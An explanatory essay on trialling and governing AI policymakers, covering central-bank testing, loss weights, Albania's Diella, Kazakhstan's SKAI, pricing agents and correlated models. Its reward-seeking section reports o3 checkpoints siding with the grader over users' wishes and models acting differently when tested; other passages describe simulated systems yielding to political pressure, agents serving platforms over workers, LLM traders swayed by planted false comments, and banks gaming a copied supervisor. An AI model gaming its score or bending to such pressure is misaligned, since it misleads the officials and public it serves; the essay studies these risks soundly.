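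Anesti, Hill and Joseph (2025) tested how well an LLM stands in for households, using one whose training text ended before British inflation surged in 2022, so it couldn't have learned about the surge. Its answers matched several patterns in surveys of real people, but according to the abstract published by the American Economic Association, the model "lacks a consistent model of consumer price inflation". Newer LLMs may be more consistent than this old one, but that could make them worse substitutes for households if the public's own views of inflation are muddled.

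A policy that succeeds in simulation is more likely to work in reality if researchers have checked the simulated people against real ones in a similar situation. DeepMind's simulated players imitated real ones, and its sharing rule also worked with new groups of people. The AI Economist lost most of its lead when real players replaced its simulated workers, which weren't modeled on real people. For a national policy, testers could use the simulation to predict how people responded to a real change that happened after the LLM's training ended. If it predicts the responses to several unfamiliar changes correctly, its prediction for the next one deserves some trust, and more if the policy also works in simulations built on different assumptions.

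Another approach is to test whether an AI can learn an economy it has never seen. In *EconEvals* (2025), Fish and colleagues gave LLM agents invented business problems: buying supplies on a budget, assigning workers to tasks, and setting prices as demand shifts. The agents don't know the rules at the start and must discover them by trial and error. A program generates each problem afresh, so the answers can't have appeared in the training text. The LLMs tested did much worse on the hard versions than on the easy ones. Those models are out of date, and today's would surely score higher.

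This is closer to what a policymaker faces in a crisis than recalling 2008 would be. But the agents had about 100 attempts at each problem and saw the results after each one. A central bank that makes eight decisions a year would need more than 12 years to make 100 attempts, and the results of each would arrive late and mixed with those of the others.

### Recording the AI's advice without following it

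The safest way to test an AI policymaker on a real economy is to collect its recommendations without acting on them. Before each meeting, the AI would submit a recommended interest rate, and the central bank would lock the record so that nobody could change it afterwards. The AI would also forecast inflation and unemployment under several possible decisions, and its forecasts for the decision the committee actually makes could be scored against what happens.

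A few years of this would show officials whether the AI makes absurd recommendations, whether its advice changes when they reword the question, and whether it drifts towards what a president has demanded. Because the AI makes no decisions, officials would not learn what effects its decisions have. They also would not learn how firms and workers behave when they know that an AI sets the rate.

Suppose, generously, that economists could look back at every decision and agree on whether the AI or the committee had been right. Assume too that the two always disagree, that each verdict is independent of the others, and that a good AI is right 60 per cent of the time. At eight decisions a year, 20 years would produce 160 verdicts. An AI no better than a coin toss would be judged right in at least 91 of them about 5 per cent of the time, and a good AI about 80 per cent of the time. A test that could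 separate skill from luck this reliably would therefore take roughly 20 years, and it would still miss a good AI about one time in five.

Each assumption makes the estimated wait too short. If the AI and the committee disagree at one meeting in four, the wait is 80 years. The simulated FOMC correctly classified about nine in ten of the Fed's decisions as a rise, a cut or a hold, and an AI that disagreed with the committee that rarely would take more than two centuries to test. The more closely an AI imitates the committee, the harder it is to prove that the AI is better. The verdicts also wouldn't be independent, since one oil shock can make all of a year's decisions look wise or foolish.

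The Fed will soon hold fewer votes on interest rates, which will make the sample smaller. According to Xinhua's *U.S. Fed holds interest rate steady ahead of midterm elections* (2026), one of its eight meetings in 2027 will cover strategy and have no rate vote, and its chair, Kevin Warsh, expects two such meetings in 2028. At six votes a year, even the 20-year estimate becomes 27 years.

Twenty central banks could run the same AI alongside their committees and collect 160 verdicts in a year. That would help, but a war or a pandemic hits most of them at once, so the number of independent verdicts would be much lower.

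### Giving it narrow authority

The next stage would let the AI act within tight limits, subject to veto by officials. It might set the interest rate within a quarter point of the committee's choice. A central bank could make this a proper experiment by choosing at random each year whether to apply the AI's rate or the committee's.

The limits that make such a trial safe also make it uninformative. Suppose a quarter-point difference lasting a year changes inflation by 0.1 percentage points, while other causes typically push inflation a full point away from its forecast. The bank would then need about 1,200 years under each arrangement to detect the difference by the same standard of proof as before. Wider limits would give an answer sooner but would also let an unproven system do more damage.

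The veto can also make the AI's record look better than it is. Say the AI makes 100 decisions, of which ten are bad, and officials veto eight of the bad ones and two good ones. The public record then shows two bad decisions in 90, or about 2 per cent, though 10 per cent of the AI's decisions were bad. If a government later dropped the veto because of that record, it would get more than four times as many bad decisions as it expected. Officials should therefore keep a list of what they vetoed and judge the AI on all 100 decisions.

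Staged trials work much better for policies that can differ from place to place and take effect quickly. If 200 towns each had their own subsidy for hiring unemployed people, the government could let an AI set it in 100 towns chosen at random and have officials set it in the rest. If employment growth typically varies between towns by two percentage points, and the AI raised growth by 0.8 points, the difference would probably be detectable within a year. Some of the gain might be jobs that moved from neighboring towns, which the government could check by comparing towns that are far apart. An AI could earn authority over hiring subsidies this way long before anyone could tell whether it should set interest rates.

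An AI policymaker's track record would apply only to the version tested. Developers replace their models every few months, and each replacement has been trained on more of the history that testers might have used. A central bank could keep the version it had tested, but after a 20-year trial it would be letting a 20-year-old system set its interest rate.

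## Whose aims an AI policymaker would serve and who would answer for it

The 20-year trial of an AI policymaker assumed that economists could look back at each decision and agree on whether the AI or the committee had been right. They often couldn't agree, even if they knew exactly what each choice would have done, because they would disagree about what the policy was meant to achieve.

### The weight on lost output

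The central bank's loss function is the squared miss on inflation plus a weight, λ, times the squared output gap. Suppose policy A leaves inflation one percentage point above target and output on trend, for a loss of 1. Policy B hits the inflation target but leaves output 1.5 per cent below trend, for a loss of 2.25λ. A is better if λ is above about 0.44, and B is better if λ is lower.

By a common rule of thumb, unemployment rises by half a percentage point for each percent of output lost. In a country with 30 million workers, B would therefore put about 225,000 people out of work. A would cost a pensioner with a fixed income of $20,000 roughly $200 a year in purchasing power. Better data would make both figures more precise, but it wouldn't determine how many pensioners should lose $200 to save one job.

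If a parliament told the system to weigh both goals equally, the system's choice would still depend on whether parliament meant inflation and output or inflation and unemployment. With output, λ is 1 and the system chooses A. With unemployment, λ is only 0.25, because unemployment moves half as much as output and the formula squares those movements, so the system chooses B.

Economists can estimate λ from evidence. They can work out which value best fits a committee's past decisions, but that value reflects what the committee wanted, which may not be what the public wants. They can also derive λ from a model of households' wellbeing. The standard models give a value well below 0.44, which favours B. But the simplest of them treat all households as alike, so a fall in output hurts everyone slightly and puts nobody out of work. Anyone who cares about who loses work can reasonably reject that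 λ.

A parliament could vote on λ and publish it, which would be more open than leaving the choice to a committee whose members never state their weights. This is an advantage of using a system that requires a value for λ. The advantage disappears if the bank instead asks an LLM for a sensible interest rate, because the LLM will then apply weights that nobody chose.

### The leanings a model brings with it

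Chupilkin (2025), in *Left Leaning Models*, tried to measure those weights with a conjoint experiment, which changes several features of a choice at once to find out how much each one matters. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini played a minister or central bank governor and scored a proposed policy from 0 (definitely reject) to 100 (definitely adopt). Each of the five policies, which included a fiscal stimulus and an interest-rate decision, came with good or bad forecasts for seven outcomes, making 640 combinations. Chupilkin ran each combination 100 times, for 64,000 answers.

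| Outcome | Better forecast | Worse forecast | Points lost with the worse forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment | Lower | Higher | 15.9 |
| Environmental harm | Emissions and pollution fall | They rise | 14.5 |
| Inequality (Gini index) | Falls by 2 points | Rises by 2 points | 14.3 |
| Financial stability | System stays stable | Bank stress more likely | 12.7 |
| Public debt | Below 60% of GDP | 90% of GDP | 9.0 |
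| Inflation | Near 2% | 5% | 7.1 |
| Economic growth | Up by 2 points | Up by 0.5 points | 2.9 |

Chupilkin concludes that the model leans to the left because it gives more weight to jobs and inequality than to growth, inflation or debt. But the ranking depends partly on how far apart the good and bad forecasts were. The Gini index differed by four points between them, a change that would take many years in most rich countries. Growth differed by only 1.5 points, and even the bad case was an improvement. Each point of inequality lowers the score by about 3.6 points, compared with 2.4 for each point of inflation and 2.0 for each point of lost growth. Measured this way, inequality has less than twice the effect of growth, rather than almost five times. Chupilkin also didn't test the scenarios on people, and many conservative voters dislike unemployment and bank failures too.

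The experiment is better evidence that the model applies its own weights to economic outcomes. In the interest-rate scenario, high unemployment took 17.5 points off a proposal and high inflation took off 12.9. Other things being equal, the model would therefore rank a policy like A, which allows some inflation to protect jobs, above one like B, and nobody at a central bank that used the model would have voted for that ranking.

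The weights also vary between models. Chupilkin repeated the stimulus scenario with four others, and unemployment had the largest effect in all of them, but its size varied widely. High unemployment lowered the package's score by 12 points with Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5 and by 42 with its Claude Sonnet 3.5. A ministry that switched from Haiku to Sonnet for better analysis would have more than tripled the weight on unemployment, perhaps without noticing.

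All five models are out of date and had to answer with a single number and no explanation, so a current model that reasons at length may weigh the outcomes differently. But the test is cheap enough for a government to run on any model it plans to use, and again whenever the developer replaces that model. The government could also tell the model how much weight to give each outcome. Whether the model would then pursue the government's aim depends partly on how the developer trained it.

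### When a system pursues the score instead of the aim

Suppose a government lets an AI system spend $1 million to get people into work, and scores it on the local unemployment rate. The area has 10,000 people in the labour force, of whom 600 are unemployed, so the rate is 6 per cent. Hiring subsidies would create 100 jobs and cut the rate to 5 per cent. For the same money, the system could put 300 unemployed people on full-time courses. They would stop looking for work, so statisticians would no longer count them as unemployed or as part of the labour force, and the rate would fall to 3.1 per cent. Through reinforcement learning, the system would learn to buy courses, even if they led to no jobs.

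Human officials also pursue scores at the expense of the aims behind them. The British economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical pattern tends to break down once policymakers rely on it for control. If the score is an AI system's only information about the government's aim, a better score, such as the number of people in work a year later, may fix the problem. The problem is harder to fix if the system correctly identifies the minister's aim as creating jobs but still maximizes the score.

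*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark et al., 2026) presents a way to detect reward-seekers, which it defines as models that act on what they believe their grader rewards. The grader is whatever assigns the score in training. The researchers, from OpenAI and the testing organisation Apollo Research, further trained models on invented documents saying that the grader rewarded one thing while users or developers wanted another. They needed this conflict because a model convinced only that the grader prefers one style of computer code might adopt that style on the assumption that the user would like it too.

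The experiment used versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a training run that included no safety training. Later versions sided with the grader more often, so reinforcement learning seems to have strengthened this tendency. The experiment covered only one run of an old model and didn't involve economic policy. Developers also train models further before releasing them, which may weaken the tendency. Still, a government can't assume that a system will follow its stated aim just because the system understands that aim.

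The same method could test the system in the jobs example. Officials would train a copy to believe that its grader rewards a low unemployment rate but that the ministry wants people in work, then see whether the copy buys courses or subsidies. Højmark and colleagues suggest using the approach for other traits that are hard to measure because models may behave differently when they detect that they are being tested. Political leanings could be one such trait, since Chupilkin's prompt told the models they were answering an academic survey.

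A system can also end up serving whoever puts pressure on it, as the simulated Fed did when it moved its rate towards the one a president publicly demanded. Whoever defines the score, compiles the statistics behind it or writes the prompt therefore has some power over policy, and the public may not know who these people are.

### Tracing responsibility through the analysis

Mustacchi argues that accountability has to begin before anyone makes a decision, because AI can shape the decision before then. A central bank's governing council can be formally responsible for an interest rate while nobody can say who was responsible for the judgement behind it. An algorithm can't defend that judgement in public or accept blame for an error. This matters especially for central banks, because their independence gives them a lot of discretion and they owe the public an explanation in return.

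She proposes that institutions keep a record whenever AI plays a material part in an analysis, so they can show what the system produced, who reviewed it, what limitations they found, whether anyone questioned or overrode it, and who took responsibility for using it. She doesn't ask central banks to publish every model.

One reply is that officials already rely on models they can't reconstruct. The Fed's main model of the American economy has hundreds of equations, and few of the people who vote on interest rates could rerun it. Mustacchi herself says that central banks have always relied on models. Their staff also adjust the results by judgement, and it's hard to reconstruct the reasoning of an economist who lowers a forecast because it "felt too high". In one respect AI is easier to examine than an economist, since a bank can give it the same data a thousand times with one figure changed,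 which wouldn't be practical with a person.

The reply is a good answer to anyone who thinks officials must understand every step. It is weaker against Mustacchi's proposal, because the record she proposes doesn't require anyone to reconstruct the model. When a conventional forecast goes wrong, a parliamentary committee can call the person who ran the model and ask which assumption failed. If an LLM wrote the risk assessment and nobody signed for it, the committee has no one to call. Keeping the record would take little work compared with the analysis itself.

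However, a record of what a system produced doesn't show what it left out. Say an AI tool condenses 4,000 interviews with companies into two pages and omits the 60 in which a firm said its bank had stopped lending. The log will show a summary that a competent official read and approved. To catch such omissions, somebody has to read some of the original interviews. Someone who read 100 at random would have about a 78 per cent chance of finding at least one of the 60, and someone who read 200 would have about a 95 per cent chance.

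The record could also make officials more timid. An official who overrides the AI and turns out to be wrong will be on record as having made that choice, but if she accepts advice that turns out to be wrong, she can blame the AI. Over time she will probably stop overriding it. A bank could reduce this bias by requiring a written reason for accepting important advice as well as for rejecting it.

The American tariffs of April 2025 show how hard it can be to establish afterwards who wrote a policy. The administration set many countries' rates by dividing the American goods trade deficit with each country by American goods imports from it, then halving the result. If the United States bought $100 billion of goods from a country and sold it $40 billion, the rate was 30 per cent. People found that several chatbots would propose something similar when asked for a simple way to balance trade, and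 some concluded that a chatbot had written the policy. The use of AI was not established, and the formula is simple enough for officials and chatbots to have reached it separately. The trade representative's office published the formula with references to academic research, and one of the economists it cited objected that it had misapplied his results. His objection holds whoever wrote the formula, but a record like Mustacchi's would have shown who did.

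### Albania's AI minister

Albania went further than any central bank, at least in name, when its prime minister, Edi Rama, made an AI system called Diella a minister in September 2025. He promised that it would rid public procurement of corruption. The country's National Agency for Information Society had built Diella as a chatbot, with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI, according to Pérez (2026) in *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción*.

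A year later, Diella appears to have no authority to award contracts. In 2026 Rama presented a new procurement system, and the Albanian government's Media and Information Agency reported in *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar* that technology would support every step while decision-making would "remain human". Diella is to oversee drafting technical specifications, calculating price limits and evaluating bids. It will also keep a virtual file on each business, drawn from more than 40 public registers, so bidders no longer have to collect the paperwork. But Rama said the government was only now ready to start building the system. According to the agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike, ministrja Ibrahimaj*, the economy minister, Delina Ibrahimaj, hopes to bring AI into procurement by the autumn of next year (apparently 2027).

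The agency that built Diella has come under investigation for alleged bid-rigging, according to ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026). The allegations concern people at the agency and don't show that Diella did anything wrong, but they expose a weakness in the plan. An AI system can evaluate every bid impartially and still give the contract to the firm a corrupt official prefers.

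Suppose two firms bid to repair a road. The first asks for $1 million and has three years' experience, and the second asks for $1.3 million and has 12. Each bid is scored out of 100 on price and on experience. The cheaper firm gets 100 for price and 25 for experience, while the other gets 77 and 100. If price counts for 80 per cent of the total, the cheaper firm wins by 85 points to 81.5. If it counts for 70 per cent, the more expensive firm wins by about 84 to 77.5. Whoever sets that weight can therefore steer the contract to either firm, and a bidder who can no longer bribe the evaluator would try to bribe that person instead.

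Under Rama's plan, Diella would oversee the specifications too, which might make them harder to rig but would give people more reason to bribe whoever configures Diella. A body independent of both the agency and the prime minister could reduce that risk by restricting access to the configuration, logging every change and rerunning a sample of past tenders.

### An AI vote at Kazakhstan's state fund

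Kazakhstan has given an AI system something closer to real authority. Samruk-Kazyna is a state holding company that controls much of the country's oil, gas, uranium, railways and electricity grid. Its *First in the Region* (2025) announced SKAI, a "digital independent member" of its board of directors with voting rights. SKAI runs on a Kazakh language model and draws on the board's decisions since 2008. *Your country's sovereign wealth fund, decided by a machine?* (Marabai, 2025) reported that SKAI can vote on strategic, financial and governance matters.

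SKAI first took part in a board meeting on 17 October 2025, when the board reviewed the fund's results for the first nine months of the year. According to Samruk-Kazyna's *Annual Report 2025*, it took part in six meetings in total. The report's appendix on SKAI doesn't record how it voted or whether it ever disagreed with anyone. In late August 2026, Samruk-Kazyna still listed SKAI on the board.

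SKAI's vote gives it little power. Samruk-Kazyna's *Board of Directors* lists eight members, including SKAI and the prime minister, who chairs the board. If all seven people vote, SKAI can affect the result only when they split four to three, by turning the narrow majority into a tie. The media analyst Vyacheslav Polovinko made a similar point to Fergana News. He added that people would write SKAI's prompts and that the public would never learn what they said. SKAI could have much more influence through the analysis it gives the other directors, and that analysis is what Mustacchi would examine.

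It's unclear whether the vote is valid. Ospanov (2025), in *AI Joins Samruk-Kazyna's Board Of Directors*, a legal analysis from the firm Unicase, points out that Kazakh company law allows only a "natural person", meaning a human, to be a director. The fund told a shareholders' association that, under its own special law, the board consists of whomever the government, its sole shareholder, elects. Ospanov answers that this rule determines who chooses the directors, but not who is eligible.

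Directors are also not allowed to delegate their duties, but somebody has to load SKAI's documents, set up its participation and sign its ballot when the board votes by post. A court might treat that person as voting in SKAI's place. This matters because the board approves large borrowings and the purchase of stakes in other companies. Ospanov advises investors to get written assurances that they will be compensated if a court cancels a decision because SKAI took part.

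SKAI's independence is doubtful too. It runs on a supercomputer that belongs to Kazakhtelecom, one of the fund's companies. A human director with a conflict of interest must declare it and abstain, but it's hard to see how SKAI would do either in a vote on Kazakhtelecom. The fund called SKAI independent at the launch, but later listed it only as a member of the board and listed four people as the independent directors.

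Later events at the fund make the contrast with human directors clearer. Smolina (2026), in *Kazakhstan Rethinks the Future of Its $96 Billion State Fund*, reports that Kazakhstan's security service detained the chief executive, Nurlan Zhakupov, on 11 November 2026 on suspicion of a corruption-related offence. Zhakupov, who also sat on the board, had called SKAI's appointment "a quantum leap". On 1 December, President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev appointed a successor and ordered proposals for reform within a month. The performance of the fund's managers is to be assessed by the end of March 2027.

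The case has no known link to SKAI, and the suspicion is unproven. But the state can detain, dismiss or assess a human executive, and knowing this may make other executives behave better. Switching SKAI off would punish nobody. If its advice was bad, the people to question would be those who chose its documents and wrote its prompts, but the published accounts of SKAI don't name them.

Tokayev also called the fund "a symbol of economic inefficiency" and alleged corruption going back to previous managements. SKAI draws on the board's decisions from those years. If it learned from them what counts as a good decision, it may have learned the habits the president now wants to end.

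### Governing a society and completing a task

In November 2026 the heads of the leading AI companies argued in public about how much authority people should ever give to AI. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported for Axios that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems once doing so is safe. They argue, much as people do for self-driving cars, that refusing becomes irrational or even unethical once AI demonstrably does better than people. Mills also quoted Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying in February that society would want AI to take over in "life-critical, safety-critical cases".

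Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that nobody should accept a "handover" of society to AI. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said he wanted people to have "agency over the future". An Anthropic spokesperson said that Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, had often argued for human control and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he favoured surrendering free will. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports his view that AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes, even where centralised control would be more efficient. He said the Axios article had blurred the difference between letting AI govern society and letting it complete a whole task, such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software. He also accused unnamed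 rivals of talking about human control without changing what they build. Axios stood by its report.

These executives all sell systems that automate work, so they have an interest in how the public sees the question. The distinction is still useful for economic policy. Estimating how many jobs policy B would eliminate is a task, while choosing between A and B is part of governing. A system that sets interest rates under a λ chosen by parliament falls in between. It is like a car that drives to an address its passenger chose. But the passenger soon finds out whether the car went to the right place, while a central bank may never learn whether another interest rate would have been better.

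The line is also easy to cross by accident. A ministry might ask an AI system to estimate job losses, then list the options, then rank them. The ministry may regard all three requests as one task, although the ranking depends on how much weight jobs get relative to prices.

One of Amodei's earlier ideas is hard to classify as delegating only tasks. In a 2024 essay he described, as one possibility, a future economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think makes sense to reward in people, and wrote that the criteria could be "derived from human values". The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (2026) noted that his reply in November did not address his earlier remarks. Human values alone would not settle the criteria, because protecting pensioners from inflation and protecting jobs both reflect human values, and somebody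 would still have to decide how much weight to give each.

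## What AI policymaking would do to markets

Even if a parliament chose the weights and an AI system followed them faithfully, the results would depend on how firms and investors responded. They would know an AI was setting policy, and many would be using AI themselves, which is why Tabarrok thinks better AI makes an economy harder to plan.

No central bank appears to have let an AI set its interest rate, so nobody has observed how markets would respond. The evidence comes from simulations and from markets where firms already use algorithms, and some of the most worrying claims are based on reasoning alone.

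### When traders can query a copy of the policymaker

In VoxEU's *Artificial intelligence as a central banker*, the economists Jon Danielsson, Robert Macrae and Andreas Uthemann imagined an AI central banker called BoB, the Bank of England Bot. BoB starts with data and forecasts, then gradually takes on more of the central bank's work, including supervising banks and advising officials in a crisis. The economists expected BoB to supervise individual banks very well on 999 days out of 1,000, but they worried about how it would perform on the remaining day and about people studying it in order to beat it.

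If BoB ran on a commercial LLM, a trader could rent the same model, give it the latest data and see what it would do. This would often help the central bank. Suppose inflation figures published on the 10th of the month are a percentage point higher than expected, and the bank won't set its rate until the 30th. If lenders can work out that BoB will raise the rate by 1.5 points, they will raise mortgage rates at once, and the policy will start to slow spending almost three weeks early. Central banks explain their thinking in public partly to get this effect.

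Exploitation begins when someone uses the copy to work out what to show the policymaker. Suppose BoB scores each bank's risk out of 100 and demands extra capital from any bank that scores above 50. One bank's loans score 60 and would lose $1 billion in a crash. The bank's AI tries 10,000 other mixes of loans on the copy and finds one that scores 49 but would lose $1.5 billion. The bank switches to that mix and holds less capital against a larger potential loss. Banks can mislead human supervisors too, but they can't test thousands of loan mixes on them first.

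Keeping the model secret might not help for long. Suppose BoB has a hidden limit on the share of a bank's lending that can go to property. Even if BoB tells the bank only whether it accepts each proposal, the bank can find the limit to within a percentage point in seven proposals by halving the remaining range each time.

The usual defence is to make the system's responses partly random. The VoxEU column argues that this would fail for supervision, because rules have to be transparent and fair, and because banks could work out the odds by watching many decisions. Fairness is a good reason not to give identical banks different rules, but the objection about odds is weaker, because random inspections can deter banks that know how likely they are. If cheating gains a bank $1 million but carries a one in ten chance of a $15 million fine, the bank loses money on average. BoB could therefore publish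 fixed rules and choose at random which banks to inspect closely.

The column also says that attackers will always have the advantage, since BoB has to watch the whole system while an attacker needs only one loophole. That seems too strong, because BoB's operators could run the same 10,000 trials before the banks do, and closing a loophole stops every bank from using it.

Interest rates are harder to exploit because a trader can't change the country's inflation figures, but a trader can publish statements that the AI might read. The simulated Fed gave way a little to a president's public demand, so a fund with a copy of such a system could test a thousand press releases to find the one that moved the rate most. This is conjecture, and a fund would have little reason to try it until a central bank gave an LLM real influence.

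Central banks can also simulate the traders. In *Interpreting the Interpreter*, Collodel (2025) used Google's Gemini to simulate 30 traders with different biases and attitudes to risk. The simulated traders read transcripts from 283 ECB press conferences and forecast interest rates. When they disagreed more about a conference, actual medium- and long-term rates tended to swing more over the next three days. The correlation was about 0.5, which leaves most of the variation unexplained. It may also be inflated, because Gemini's training text probably covers how markets reacted to many of these conferences.

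A central bank could use this method to find confusing passages in a speech before giving it. But if traders read the speech with the same LLM, both the bank and the traders would miss whatever the LLM misreads.

### Ten forecasters and ten copies of one

Suppose ten forecasters predict inflation, and each typically misses by one percentage point. If their errors are independent, the high forecasts partly cancel the low ones, and the average of the ten typically misses by 0.32 points. If the ten are copies of one model with the same data, they all make the same error, and the average typically misses by a full point.

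Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, use a formula that covers the cases in between:

variance of the average error = (1 − ρ) × σ² / N + ρ × σ²

Here N is the number of forecasters and σ (sigma) is the typical size of one forecaster's error. The correlation between their errors, ρ (rho), is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. Adding forecasters shrinks the first term but does not change the second. With ρ at 0.5, the average of ten forecasts typically misses by 0.74 points, and the average of a thousand by 0.71.

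The danger is greater when institutions act on the forecasts. Suppose ten banks each use a model with a 10 per cent chance of wrongly recommending that the bank sell its government bonds. On average one bank sells by mistake, whether the models are independent or identical. But five or more banks will sell by mistake together only about one time in 600 if the models are independent, while all ten will do so one time in ten if the models are identical. A supervisor that uses the same model will probably approve the sales, since its check repeats the banks' error.

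This can happen even if banks buy different models. The VoxEU column points out that banks all want the highest profit the rules allow, so their systems become more alike as they get closer to the best answer. A supervisor that favours the best available methods would make the systems even more similar.

Ross and colleagues found some support for this. They gave seven LLMs 64 trading scenarios and set aside the part of each model's trading that its response to the gap between price and true value could explain. The remaining behaviour was more similar in pairs of models that scored higher on general ability tests. Having the same developer had no significant effect on similarity, so a bank that switches vendors may gain less diversity than it expects. They estimate that averaging over any number of models would remove only about half the variance in this remaining behaviour. The evidence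 is thinner than 21 separate results would be, because the 21 pairs come from only seven models and each model appears in six pairs.

They then built a simulated market in which LLMs replaced traders who bought and sold at random. With accurate information, the price tracked the asset's true value more closely as the share of LLMs grew. The researchers next gave each LLM eight comments per round claiming that the displayed value was 25 to 30 per cent too high. With only LLMs trading, the average pricing error rose to between five and seven times the baseline. Claude Sonnet 4.6 traded in the right direction 42 per cent of the time, below the 50 per cent expected by chance.

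The comments told the LLMs to trade on the lower value, and the random traders couldn't read them. The experiment therefore measures the damage when every trader falls for the same false story, but it is weak evidence of how easily real funds would fall for one. Each run also used copies of a single LLM.

Using similar AI models could make markets calmer on ordinary days. *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025) found that LLMs in simulated markets kept prices close to true value and showed little tendency to form bubbles, but their strategies varied less than people's. This fits the VoxEU column's prediction that AI control will reduce everyday swings and make extreme ones more likely.

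That prediction has barely been tested in real markets. In a June 2026 speech at an ECB forum, Bank of England deputy governor Sarah Breeden said that trading firms mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research, though this could change quickly (*Agents of change*, Breeden, 2026). The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) record a more immediate concern among members from banks, technology companies and universities that vendors can change their models at short notice, which could alter the behaviour of many customers at once. Some members also asked whether AI poses any new risk compared with the trading algorithms that markets have used for years.

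### Pricing algorithms that stop undercutting

Firms already let software set many of their prices, so there is evidence from real markets as well as from simulations. In 2020, Calvano and colleagues showed that programs trained by Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning, could learn to hold prices above the competitive level in a simulated market. Fish and colleagues later studied whether LLMs would do the same without instructions to collude. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) includes both studies in the history it recounts.

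Pricing software can keep prices high without any agreement between sellers. Suppose two shops sell the same printer paper, which costs them $10 a box. Customers buy 100 boxes a week from the cheaper shop, or 50 from each if the prices match. If both charge $16, each makes $300 a week. A shop that cuts its price to $15.90 makes $590 that week. But if its rival retaliates and both prices end up at $10.10, each shop makes $5 a week from then on. A program that maximizes only this week's profit will undercut the rival, while one that factors in retaliation will leave the price at $16.

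Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, tested programs in a market much like this. They first paired seven standard learning programs in all 28 combinations. After ten million rounds, 25 of the pairings had prices close to cost. LLMs behaved differently depending on how the researchers set them up:

- LLMs that saw the full record of both firms' prices, and chose a new price every round, kept prices high.
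- LLMs that saw a summary of their own results, and chose the odds of charging various prices once every 25 rounds, moved towards the competitive price when they played each other.
- In some markets that mixed different set-ups, one LLM held its price high while the other regularly undercut it, and both could still charge more than cost.

A competition authority that inspected only the model and its prompt could therefore miss what mattered. Bichler and colleagues avoid the word "collusion" because of its legal meaning. If collusion legally requires an agreement, two programs that each expect the other to retaliate may not be breaking the law, even though customers pay the same $16.

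Later studies showed that the Q-learning results depended on the programs' settings, the structure of the market and whether all the firms used the same program. Among the standard programs that produced competitive prices, those that learned only from their own profits took between 100,000 and ten million rounds to settle near cost. A shop that changed its price every hour would need more than 11 years to complete 100,000 rounds.

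Outside the laboratory, *Institutional AI* (2026) notes that automated pricing is widespread on Amazon's marketplace. *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (2026) cites several studies that found higher prices where firms used pricing algorithms, including one of American rental housing. Another, by Assad and colleagues, found that where two German petrol stations competed, margins rose only if both had adopted pricing software. The researchers had to infer adoption from changes in how stations set prices, and this older software didn't use LLMs. Still, these are effects observed in real markets, and nobody has such evidence yet for AI trading agents.

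The spread of pricing agents could also mislead an AI central banker. If the firms behind a fifth of consumer spending adopted them in the same year and raised prices by 10 per cent, inflation would rise by two percentage points, say from 2 to 4 per cent, and the Taylor rule would raise the interest rate by three points. The higher rate would reduce employment without restoring competition, and inflation would have fallen back anyway once the firms had finished adopting the agents. A system trained on decades in which people set prices might make the same mistake, as might a human central banker, but a competition authority could tell either of them what had happened.

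### What income reveals when an agent chooses the hours

Governments tax income because they can't observe how productive people are or how hard they work. Economists can still learn a lot from income if people choose their own hours. A driver who works the hours that suit her best loses almost nothing by working one hour less, because the last hour was barely worth working. If a small tax rise leads her to drop that hour, the government can ignore the effect on her wellbeing of working less, as Saez's formula does.

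*Welfare-Opaque Income* (Zhang, Xu and Chen, 2026) examines what happens if an AI agent chooses a worker's hours. Suppose two drivers, Ana and Bea, each earn $20 an hour, keep $14 of it after tax and work 44 hours a week. Ana's agent belongs to a platform that wants more cars on the road. She would need $18 to make up for the tiredness and time away from home in her 44th hour, and would rather have stopped at 40. Bea's agent underestimates how much she wants to work. She would need only $10 for her 44th hour, and would like to work 48.

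A tax rise now leads both agents to cut an hour of work. Losing that hour leaves Ana about $4 better off and Bea about $4 worse off. The tax office sees each person's weekly earnings fall from $880 to $860.

Zhang and colleagues call this income "welfare-opaque". They show that a tax change can affect people's wellbeing differently in two economies with the same incomes and the same responses to the change. To find the best tax rate, a government therefore needs to know the gap between what the last hour pays a worker and what it costs her, which Saez's formula leaves out. The gap is −$4 for Ana and +$4 for Bea, and it matters most for workers whose hours respond most to tax. A higher marginal rate does some good by reducing overwork if most workers are like Ana, but does extra harm if most are like Bea. A government that knew only a range for the gap could still calculate a range for the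 effect of a small reform.

To see whether agents differ in this way, Zhang and colleagues ran five LLMs a total of 4,500 times. The LLMs chose a worker's weekly hours from a list that showed each option's after-tax income, unmet needs, fatigue and overall score. When asked only to serve the worker, they picked the option with the highest score essentially every time. When the researchers added a conflicting objective, Claude mostly kept to that option, GLM mostly moved towards lower earnings, GPT-mini mostly moved towards higher earnings, and Qwen moved in both directions. When the researchers replaced the displayed scores with a formula, the LLMs followed the intended ranking much less often, so an agent could choose the wrong hours even without a conflict of interest.

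The experiment involved no real workers, and nobody has measured the size of the gap in practice. Platforms have long influenced drivers' hours without LLMs, so part of the problem may already exist. The problem matters more for an AI tax-setter than for a legislature, because a system that adjusts rates automatically from income data could move them in the wrong direction for years even if all the data were correct.

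Faithful agents could find the kind of tax avoidance that simulated workers discovered in the AI Economist, and they would respond to small tax changes that busy people ignore. Reported incomes would then react more strongly to taxes than past data suggest, so tax rates based on those data would be too high.

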